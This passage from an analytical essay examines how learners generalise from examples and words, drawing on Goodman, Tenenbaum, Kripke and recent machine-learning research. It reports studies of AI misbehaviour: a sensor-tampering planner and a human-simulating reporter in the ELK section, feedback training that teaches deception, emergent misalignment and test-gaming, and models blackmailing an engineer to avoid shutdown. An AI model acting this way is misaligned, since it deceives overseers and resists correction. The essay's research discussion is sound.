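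Tenenbaum explains these answers with Bayes' rule and one assumption, that somebody drew the examples at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule. If a rule h has |h| members, each particular number then has a probability of 1/|h| of coming up on a given draw, and a particular sequence of n draws has a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. For the four examples, some of the rules that fit compare like this (leaving 1 out of the powers of two):

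| Rule | Members | Probability of drawing 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 |
| Powers of two except 32 and 4 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Each example that fits both rules shifts the odds further towards the smaller one, because four powers of two in a row would be very unlikely if the rule were "even numbers". The choice of inputs is therefore evidence in the number game, whereas in Ellis and Gulwani's spreadsheet the rows were already there and the user supplied only the outputs, so examples could not change the relative weights of two consistent rules.

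But the size principle also favours rules with arbitrary exceptions. It favours "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two" by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1, and leaving out 4 as well raises this to about 5 to 1. The players nevertheless accepted 32 and 4. Since the examples slightly favour the rules with exceptions, only the prior can rule them out.

More examples would eventually reveal a real exception, because 32 should appear at some point if it satisfies the rule. Suppose the prior gives "powers of two except 32" a thousandth of the weight of "powers of two". The learner should switch to the rule with the exception after 38 draws without a 32, since (6/5)³⁸ is just over 1,000. Someone who gives only four examples is relying on the learner's prior to decide between the two rules.

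Tenenbaum's prior covers 5,083 rules, most of which are intervals, such as the numbers from 16 to 23. The rest are sets such as the primes, the squares, the multiples of small numbers, and the numbers that end in the same digit. Rules with exceptions aren't included, so they have a prior probability of zero. Tenenbaum chose these two families because a statistical analysis of people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are had revealed groups of both kinds, such as {2, 4, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 4}.

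With this prior, the model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the players' ratings, compared with 74 per cent for a version without the size principle.

People's judgements determined the list, but a mathematician who had never met a human being might well write down much of it, because primes and squares matter in any number theory. But "ends in 6" depends on counting in tens, which people probably do because they have ten fingers. A prior can therefore mix predicates that come from the subject matter with predicates that only people would use, and nothing in the prior marks which are which.

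### What the learner assumes about the teacher

The figure of 4,800 to 1 depends on how the examples arose. Suppose instead that somebody drew four numbers at random from 1 to 100 and got 16, 8, 2 and 64, and that the teacher said "yes" to each. Both rules give those answers with certainty, so the examples no longer favour "powers of two" over "even numbers". The learner has the same numbers and labels in both cases, so it needs a fact about the teacher that the examples don't contain to know which calculation applies. This is a second way for information about people to enter the learner.

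If a computer draws the examples from the cases that fit the rule, an engineer can tell the learner so without mentioning human minds. But people usually choose the examples themselves, and a helpful teacher considers how the learner will interpret them. A teacher who meant "even numbers" would avoid offering four powers of two, because the learner would infer "powers of two" instead. To benefit from this, the learner has to represent what the teacher expects it to conclude. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, notes that models of this kind of teaching require teacher and learner to reason about each other's beliefs. A learner that does so has a model of humans by almost any definition, although the model may cover only how people teach.

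A wrong assumption about how the teacher chose examples can cause serious errors. Spreadsheet users often type an example into the first row just because it comes first. A learner that treated that row as a random draw, or as a careful choice, would be far too confident in the rule it inferred.

People don't apply the size principle reliably either. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed it more often when the experiment made clear that the examples came from the category in question, but still not consistently. Building the principle into a machine is therefore not enough to make it interpret examples as a person would.

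Designers can avoid much of this by letting the learner choose the inputs, as in the questioning procedures described in the section on what examples leave open. If the learner picks 32 and the user only answers yes or no, the choice of 32 reveals nothing about the user, so the learner needs no theory of how people select examples.

### Priors fitted to human answers

Tenenbaum wrote the list of rules by hand. Ellis replaced it with rules written in English by a language model, and fitted the prior directly to human answers. The model proposes candidate rules from the examples, and a second model translates each one into a short Python program that determines which cases satisfy it. The system then weights the candidates with Bayes' rule. For the prior, a small network turns each rule's English phrase into 384 numbers, which the system combines in the same kind of weighted sum as Ellis and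 Gulwani's spreadsheet ranking. The spreadsheet ranking learned its weights from the outputs that users wanted, but the new system learned them from participants' judgments. If 70 per cent of participants said that a test case belonged with the examples, the fitting procedure adjusted the weights to bring the predicted probability close to 0.7.

With 50 to 100 proposed rules, the fitted prior predicted the players' ratings in Tenenbaum's game very closely. Writing the rules in Python instead of English made the predictions much worse, even with a fitted prior. When GPT-4 answered on its own, its ratings were quite unlike people's. Ellis points out that this doesn't make GPT-4 wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60.

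Ellis then tested the system on a task with correct answers, using data from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 1,596 people had tried to learn 112 concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest one in the group", by guessing and then seeing the answers. The system accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their responses on sequences of examples it had not been fitted to. Its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of theirs and higher than GPT-4's. Fitting the prior was essential for this task, because the unfitted prior was too sensitive to how a rule was phrased.

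The fitted prior also worked on new concepts. Ellis asked 16 more people to learn "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". The system correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two batches of examples. It predicted that they would need four batches for the second, but they needed three. A rival system with 28 hand-picked logical building blocks could not express either concept.

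Two details of these results bear on step 5. When Ellis fitted the prior to the correct answers instead of people's answers, the system became slightly more accurate than people but predicted their answers less well. Getting a task right and matching human judgement are therefore separate targets, even in a toy domain. The system also predicted particular mistakes that people made. In one case the rule was "the largest shape, provided it is blue", and both the people and the system seem to have learned "the largest of the blue shapes".

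A prior fitted in this way is a model of human judgement, since Ellis chose it for how well it predicts what people say. Somebody could use it to mislead people by searching for true examples that would lead them to a false rule. But the fitted part consists of about 400 numbers concerning shapes and integers, with no information about whom people trust or what they fear. The language models that propose and translate the rules contain far more of that information because they learned from human writing, so they are the first concern for an engineer worried about manipulation.

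### Vision networks trained on human similarity judgements

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar fitting on a much larger scale, using the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat because they rely on superficial features such as background colour.

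The human data came from an existing collection called THINGS. As Muttenthaler and colleagues report, it contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, but they concern only 1,854 pictures. A large network trained directly on so few pictures would overfit them and lose much of what it had already learned. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

1. They took a vision network that others had already trained and left it unchanged, but added a simple adjustment to its output. They fitted the adjustment to people's choices and to how uncertain people were about them.
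2. They used the adjusted network, which they call the teacher, to produce millions of artificial odd-one-out answers about a million new pictures.
3. They trained other networks on these answers.

The teacher's choices matched people's 61.7 per cent of the time on test data. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and because people often disagree with each other, no predictor could be expected to score more than about 67 per cent.

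To test the other networks, the researchers collected new answers from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority's choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time, and the retrained ones 66 to 69 per cent. An individual person matched the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time, so for these pictures a retrained network predicts what most people will say better than another person's answer does. On finer distinctions within a category, the retrained networks scored 59 to 63 per cent, slightly below the human figure of 66.

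Retraining also made the networks better at predicting how long people hesitated. People tended to take longer to choose when a retrained network's answer was less certain. The correlation was about 0.5 for the broad categories, compared with about 0 to 0.2 for the original networks.

The retrained networks were better at learning tasks from examples, which supports step 3. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave several networks one labelled picture per category on ten sets of images. Retraining improved the result in 32 of 40 cases, and on a set of pets it made one network 2.7 times as accurate. The retrained networks also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and their accuracy on photographs chosen to fool networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Retraining helped because it changed which things the networks treated as similar. One network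 originally placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colour, texture and background. After retraining, it placed them near other animals, so a single lizard could serve as an example of "animal".

These experiments show how closely sharing people's concepts can be linked to predicting people. The researchers wanted networks that organise pictures as people do, and they got them by training a teacher to predict people's choices. No part of a finished network is labelled as a model of a person, and the network can sort photographs without estimating what anyone would say. But anyone can extract such an estimate by comparing the similarities the network assigns to three pictures. This makes the network an implicit human model, which Kumar and Garrabrant's definition includes.

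But this knowledge is narrow. Knowing that people will reject the starfish hardly helps a system persuade its overseers to leave it running. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable.

Some safety researchers regard this kind of transfer as the goal. *Human inductive biases*, an entry in a review of AI safety work, describes a research agenda with an estimated four full-time researchers. Its premise is that humans learn trust and honesty, and that future AI systems might learn them too if we understood how humans do. The agenda is nearly the reverse of Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal.

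### Learning what the teacher would say

A learner that models its teacher can adopt the wrong rule because it does so. Suppose a teacher labels numbers as prime or not prime and wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). If 91 never comes up, the intended rule, "prime", and a second rule, "what this teacher would call prime", both fit all the labels. If 91 does come up, only the second rule fits, and no label from this teacher can count against it. In this respect the ambiguity is worse than grue, because a green emerald first examined after t would refute the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue.

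In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treat this as a central problem for making powerful AI safe. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened. The model may contain information about the tampering, and the aim is to extract it.

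The obvious method is to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for situations they can understand. One reporter that fits these answers translates the prediction model's contents into plain statements. Another that fits them answers with whatever a person watching the video would conclude. The two reporters give different answers when the video is misleading, which is when an honest answer is most valuable.

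Attempts to exclude the second reporter with a general test have run into counterexamples. One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary with details in the prediction model that a person could not see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter that simulates a person could pass by using those details as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations the simulated person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary as the test requires, without being any more truthful.

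Christiano had considered a more direct remedy earlier in 2021, in *avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. If the system knows too little about people to predict their answers, it may have to fall back on answering truthfully. Christiano connects the idea with Kumar and Garrabrant's post, but expects it to fail for three reasons:

- Information leaks. Anything people have made reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The system could reuse this to predict their answers, while a truthful reporter might gain nothing from it.
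- The training answers are themselves information about people, and may be enough for the system to infer how people picture the world.
- Safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that is becoming more and more capable.

It would also be difficult to test whether the hiding had worked. One could train a second system to extract facts about people from the first, and penalise the first whenever the second succeeded. But the second system must not already contain those facts, or its success would not show that they came from the first, and it is hard to train a system to extract facts about people without teaching it about them.

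Christiano concluded that hiding information is probably not a good approach, and preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans. But hiding information does block the particular arguments he had used to show that the problem is hard, so he was open to returning to it if everything else failed.

Christiano's first reason creates a conflict for anyone who wants to teach a machine by example. A good prior for human tasks should contain the concepts that come naturally to people, but those concepts are also among the facts a designer would have to hide. How serious the conflict is depends on the prior, because a learner needs more than human concepts to imitate a mistaken observer. It also has to work out what the observer can see and which errors the observer tends to make. Flash Fill's store of names and date formats contains no information about either. A prior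 like Ellis's, fitted closely enough to reproduce human mistakes, contains some information about the errors.

Later evidence suggests that the danger is real for systems that have models of humans. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. It also cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that such training can reward deception when the people giving feedback see only part of what happens. Because language models learn from human writing before they receive any feedback, these experiments don't show whether hiding information about people would have helped. Hiding it is no longer an option for the leading general-purpose systems, which all learn from human writing, but it is still possible for specialised systems that learn from other data.

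### Tasks scored by nature or by a proof checker

Every case so far involves a person whose intention the learner has to recover, but some valuable tasks do not. One is predicting the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. Laboratories supply the examples by measuring real proteins, for instance with X-rays. Many rules still fit any finite set of measurements, so steps 1 and 2 of the objection hold and the learner needs a prior. Step 3 fails because a good prior here has to suit proteins, whether or not its predicates would make sense to a biologist.

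A weaker form of the teacher problem remains. A learner can learn to predict what the instrument would report instead of the shape the protein has in a living cell. The two can differ because X-ray measurements usually require the protein to be in a crystal. But a model of how crystals distort proteins would not help the learner manipulate people. Human concepts still affect the choice of what to measure and predict. Biologists decided that the shape was worth knowing, and they have studied some proteins much more than others, often because of their importance in medicine.

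In proof search, which Kumar and Garrabrant list as a human-independent task, the examples and the prior matter even less to what counts as success. A program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Any proof that passes is acceptable, so the search system doesn't have to infer which one somebody had in mind. The system can use any prior, since a poor one only makes the search slower.

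Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits hardly applies to the result, because nobody has to rely on the system's account of a proof or on whether the proof looks convincing.

The worry still applies to Claude, the system that found the proof. Claude learned from human writing and contains an extensive model of humans, and Alpöge guided the approach. The case therefore shows that engineers can judge such a system's output without relying on human approval, but not that a system with no information about people could have found the proof.

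People also have to choose the problem and state it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. For some inputs s, zeta is the infinite sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, but the sum doesn't converge in the region the hypothesis concerns, so mathematicians define zeta there by extending it in the only smooth way possible. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its mathematical library assigns the value 0 to a sum of this kind that doesn't converge. If someone copied the sum into Lean as the whole definition, every point in the region would be a zero, and the hypothesis as stated would be false. The two definitions agree wherever the sum converges, as green and grue agree before t, and Lean would accept either. The library contains the right one because the mathematicians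 who wrote it knew which function Riemann meant.

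## Whether natural language escapes the problem

The objection counts against specifying tasks by examples only if some other method does better. The obvious alternative is words. A user who types "extract the year" above the column of citations rules out "first number" and "last number" without giving a second example. But people learn the word "year" from examples too, and so does any machine that understands it, so the same problem may just arise earlier, when the word is learned.

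### Quus and gavagai

The philosopher Saul Kripke made the best-known argument that words are no better off. His book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, though Kripke was careful to call it "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and defines a rival to addition:

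x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

A person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum the person has done before but gives 5 for this one. The sceptic asks what fact about the person's past makes it true that they meant plus.

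Stating a rule does not answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret the words in the rule. Suppose the rule for adding 68 and 57 is to count out 68 marbles, count out another 57, push the heaps together and count the result. The person has counted only finitely many heaps so, as Dorst explains, perhaps by "count" they meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless somebody made the heap by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items. Quounting such a heap gives 5. Any further rule will contain further words, which the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way.

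Grue raises a question about what will happen, which we can answer by examining an emerald after t. Quus raises a question about what a word meant. Doing more sums can't settle that, because the dispute is over which answer to a sum agrees with the earlier meaning. Kripke used grue to explain this contrast, in a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking discusses in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993). Goodman asks why we don't predict that grass will go on being grue. The sceptic about meaning asks how we know that "green" didn't mean grue all along, so that after t we should apply the word to the sky and no longer to the grass.

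In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist living among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since all of these are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate the local word for "same", and any of the three meanings can fit the answer if that word is translated to suit it.

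"Green" and "grue" apply to different emeralds, whereas the three translations of "gavagai" all apply in every situation where someone might say it. Quine's puzzle is therefore the least worrying for someone assigning a task, since a machine that sorts photographs by whether they contain gavagai will sort them the same way on all three translations. The difference could matter if the user asked how many gavagai there were, but then the machine would also need to understand "how many".

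Kripke's quus is more worrying. If a machine has encountered the word "add" only with small numbers, the instruction "add these columns" leaves the answers for large numbers as open as a set of worked examples would. The instruction works only if the machine extends the words to new cases as the user does. Dorst thinks that Goodman's riddle, as Goodman understood it, is a special case of Kripke's.

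A large body of text makes the odd readings harder to maintain. Someone who holds that "plus" means quus also has to reinterpret "count", then "heap" or "total", then the words people use in shops and banks when the totals have to agree. A list of twenty sums requires none of these further reinterpretations. The odd reading can still be made to fit all the text, so the text doesn't refute the sceptic. But each reinterpreted word makes the odd reading longer to state, which gives a learner that starts with a moderate preference for the ordinary reading more and more reason to keep it.

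### Text as a record of entrenchment

Goodman's theory suggests why words should help. Human writing contains much of the record of past projections that he called entrenchment. It is full of predictions and generalisations about copper, years and green things, but has almost none about grue things outside philosophy. A language model learns to predict the next word in such text, so it has absorbed much of what Goodman thought a learner needs.

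Dorst considers a blunt solution to the riddle, which is to list all the projectible predicates, for which a dictionary would be a good start. Dorst suspects Goodman would answer that the list works only for readers who give each word its customary meaning, so the solution still depends on custom. This may be a fair philosophical objection, but for an engineer it is close to a description of what training on text achieves, since the model learns the words together with a great many examples of their customary use.

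Goodman also thought that only habit distinguishes projectible predicates from others, and he called them "chance choices sanctified by habit". If that were true of all predicates, and not just of conventions such as date formats, a machine would need records of human behaviour to find the ones humans project.

A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 supplies log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, if all the words are equally likely. Typing "year" could therefore convey roughly as much information as 15 or 16 well-chosen labels. But 16 bits are too few to define a calendar year from scratch. The word suffices only because the learner already has its definition, along with tens of thousands of others that the user might have picked.

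This is also why someone following Kumar and Garrabrant's advice would not use language. The text from which a machine learns the word "year" also describes what people believe, what they fear and how others have persuaded them. An engineer could try to remove those parts, but most human writing is about people.

### The same examples with different instructions

Researchers can compare the two channels by holding the examples fixed and changing the words. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, using two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. They gave each version 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, the texts labelled 1 were all positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the models on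 1,200 texts where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

Without any instruction, both versions were much more likely to use sentiment than topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a particular word. Most people would probably choose sentiment too. On harder tasks with pairs of sentences, the basic version, davinci, tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, used the feature that the creators of the data intended.

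Si and colleagues then tried to move the model to the other feature by adding an instruction, replacing "0" and "1" with meaningful labels such as "short" and "long", or replacing half the examples with ones that fitted only the intended feature. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature on one set of sentence pairs, where it usually preferred to judge whether the first sentence implied the second. A score of 50 per cent would mean no preference.

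| Intended feature | Ambiguous examples only | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Half the examples replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Second sentence contains a negation | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| Second sentence is longer or shorter | 27.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| The sentences share their words | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

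For the first feature, a pair of well-chosen label words helped far more than eight new examples. For the last two, label words helped little or made things worse, and examples did somewhat better. People often distinguish writing by text type but rarely by whether two sentences share words, so the pattern is roughly what Goodman's theory would predict. But the model may simply have been bad at measuring length and overlap, regardless of which task it inferred.

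The basic version hardly responded to instructions. Across all tasks, an instruction to use the less favoured feature lowered its average score from 46.9 to 44.5 per cent, while meaningful labels raised it to 62.5 per cent. It had been trained on a vast amount of human text and could use a word's associations, but it had not learned to follow instructions.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* reports a similar test that included people. Each participant saw two labelled sentences of the kind described earlier, such as one about a dog in a meadow, and had to label a third. When the key words of the instruction were blanked out, people and most models were right about half the time, as expected when two rules fit the examples. With the full instruction, people were perfect on five of the six tasks and the best models came close. The blanked-out version also revealed a human bias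 towards one feature, whether the sentence contained a negation. People scored 100 per cent when that was the intended feature, but the models did not.

The researchers also replaced the instruction with up to 20 examples. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating them, so after eight examples the chance that an ideal learner would still have to guess is less than 1 per cent. Every model did considerably worse than the ideal learner, and the people did worse than the best model, perhaps partly because they were tired. The standard davinci model improved greatly after further training on 272 ambiguous sets of examples from four of the tasks, and the improvement carried over to the other two. Unambiguous sets from the same tasks did not help. As with the bags of marbles, the model learned something from the earlier tasks about how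 to learn the later ones.

### Descriptions that passed on a human bias

The language models in those tests had learned from human writing before the experiment began. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) started with a small network that had no such training. (The first author is Sreejan Kumar of Princeton, not the Ramana Kumar who wrote with Garrabrant.) The network's task was to find all the red squares on a hidden four-by-four board while uncovering as few white ones as possible.

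People created the boards through a chain of guesses. Each participant saw a board with one square covered and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant received the result with a different square covered. Over many rounds, the boards drifted towards patterns that people find natural, such as lines and letter shapes. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network on the statistics of these boards and had it generate new ones. The new boards matched the human ones in features like the number of red squares but looked less orderly.

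People did better on the human boards than on the machine-made ones. The small network did better on the machine-made boards, even though it had trained only on human ones. The researchers then trained it to also predict a numerical summary of a written description of the board. When people had written the descriptions, using phrases like "U shape", the network improved on human boards and got worse on machine-made ones. When a template generated the descriptions by listing the row and column of every red square, the network still did better on machine-made boards. The same language model produced the summaries in both cases, so the difference came from what the descriptions contained.

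Kumar and colleagues also produced a human-like bias without human descriptions, by training on short drawing programs instead. The program-writing software could name and reuse recurring sequences of steps, and programs without these reusable parts did not clearly produce the bias. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when the software could reuse steps in this way. By compressing the boards, the software had found some of the same shapes as people, including the "U shape". But the boards came from people's guesses, so the reusable parts had a human source too. English descriptions are a convenient record of human predicates, but the things people make or choose also record them.

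### Narrow examples with wide effects

Larger models with much more human knowledge can draw surprisingly broad conclusions from narrow examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on archaic bird names answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The training examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "write as someone would have in the 1800s", and the model adopted something close to the second. Goodman's problem arises here too, although the unintended rule, unlike grue, is one a historian would find natural.

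Emergent misalignment is a more troubling case. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the first demonstration, in which models trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on harmless but odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became more likely to give misaligned answers on other subjects. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

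One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from text, and that later training selects a helpful assistant from among them. A programmer who quietly leaves security holes in a customer's code is probably a bad character in other ways, so a model that tends to learn whole characters rather than isolated habits will change more than its code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives direct evidence for this in one mid-sized model. Before any narrow training, the researchers found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that were associated with different kinds of character. Blocking those directions during training reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the same activity to a model without narrow training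 made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

The structure that made the model generalise beyond the examples therefore existed before it was trained on them. The experiment doesn't show whether this structure came from training on human text or from the training that made the model an assistant. Blocking the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the method can't yet separate the two rules that fit the examples.

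Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that, after a suitable rescaling, the rate of a behaviour on the trained subject predicts its rate on other subjects along a nearly straight line. Models of different sizes from two families, Qwen and Llama, lie on about the same line. Gentler or shorter training reduces the spread to other subjects mostly because the model learns less in the first place. The models seem to share an inductive bias, which could come from similar training text or similar designs.

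### One sentence that changes what the examples teach

Tan and colleagues found that a short instruction can change what a model learns from such examples. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without an instruction, the model also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. The researchers then put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, left the answers unchanged, and removed the sentence for the test. The model answered in English, though often in capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

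They call this inoculation prompting. It seems backwards that naming a habit in the instruction prevents the model from acquiring it. They suggest that the instruction makes the habit unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this could work. Suppose that before training the model answers in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without an instruction to do so, and 99 per cent of the time with one. Compare the hypothesis "always answer in Spanish" with the hypothesis "carry on as before". Without the instruction, one Spanish answer favours the first by 100 to 1, and ten favour it by 10²⁰ to 1. With the instruction, one answer favours it by only 1.01 to 1, and ten by about 1.1 to 1. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any less surprising, so the model still learns those. A fact about where the examples came from also changed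 what they were evidence for in Tenenbaum's number game. Fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the effect is in the direction the rule predicts.

The same method reduces emergent misalignment. When models were trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks or odd tastes, including the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers afterwards, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The meaning of the sentence matters. For insecure code, a prompt mentioning that the assistant's code often has subtle errors worked, but a very similar prompt without that part did not. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a related result from reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Telling the model that gaming its tests was acceptable removed the wider misalignment, although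 the model still learned to game them.

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that a sentence can acquire its influence from how it has been used, even if that use was brief and artificial. They first taught a smaller model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob", which previously had no connection with Spanish, now worked about as well as "You always speak in Spanish". "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than the plain instruction about capitals, and they could not explain why.

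In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a problem much like the tank classifier. A model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, but in the training data every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The test data reversed the pattern. Training the model with instructions to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience made it rely on ambience much less in the test, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

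That success depends on someone noticing the false pattern, and the researchers knew about it because they had put it into the data themselves. Someone who photographed tanks without noticing the weather could not have written an instruction about sunshine. A general warning may sometimes be enough, as the sentence about malice was, but Wichers and colleagues found that specific instructions worked better than vague ones on the reviews.

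The exact wording also matters in ways that would surprise a human reader. In a test meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues could often predict which instructions would work by checking how strongly each one produced the unwanted behaviour before training. This check failed for a model that had not learned to follow instructions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that even when an instruction works, later prompts can bring the suppressed behaviour back.

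Examples can also override an instruction. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a model trained under an instruction that mentioned only cyberattacks. All the harmful training examples fitted both "cyberattack" and "harmful", and the model learned to flag harmful requests in general. Adding ordinary instruction-following training largely corrected this. A model may learn to ignore its instruction if the training examples never require reading it.

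### Showing the right action and explaining it

The largest published comparison of this kind concerns Anthropic's Claude models. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously wrong things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct this by further training.

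They first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, kept the transcripts in which Claude did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples. Next they used similar dilemmas but had Claude write its answers under additional instructions about honesty and respect for rules, which they removed before training. Claude's actions were still right, but its answers more often explained the ethical reasons for them. In a third set, the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

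| Training material | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Right actions in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right actions with reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Right actions with reasons, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice achieved the same result as training on the larger set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the advice resembled the test much less. The advice also generalised better to a separate, broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in an older version of them.

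If a model has seen only refusals to blackmail, the rule "don't do this in stories of this kind" fits those examples as well as any general principle does. More refusals in similar stories would fit both rules, just as more green emeralds observed before t would fit both "green" and "grue". An explanation of a refusal includes the principle, and a conversation about someone else's dilemma is a case the narrow rule doesn't cover.

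Kutasov and colleagues also tried material with no demonstrations in the usual format. They trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Neither dealt with the test scenarios, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and in further experiments the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think that where safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on its "pretraining prior", meaning what it learned from general text about how an AI in such a story would act. Much of that text is science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

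The comparison doesn't cleanly separate examples from words, because the advice also consists of examples, in this case examples of writing. The answers with reasons also differed from the plain ones in quality, which mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. They tested only their own company's models and say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. But the number of examples and the actions shown don't easily explain the contrast between 15 and 3 per cent, since a check with equal numbers of transcripts gave similar results.

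### Words for a learner without human text

All the language models in these experiments were trained on human text before they were given a task, and this affected their use of examples as much as their use of words. GPT-3 generalized by sentiment rather than punctuation without an instruction, and a model could generalize from bird names to the nineteenth century only because its earlier training had covered that period. The experiments show that a few words can redirect a learner that already has a human prior, often more efficiently than further examples can. They don't measure how well examples alone would work for a learner without that prior, which could not understand the instructions at all. Sreejan Kumar's small network comes closest to such a learner, but its training in English came through a language model.

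Natural language makes tasks much easier to specify, but it requires the machine to have most of what a human model contains. It is therefore not a separate solution for someone who wants to avoid human models.

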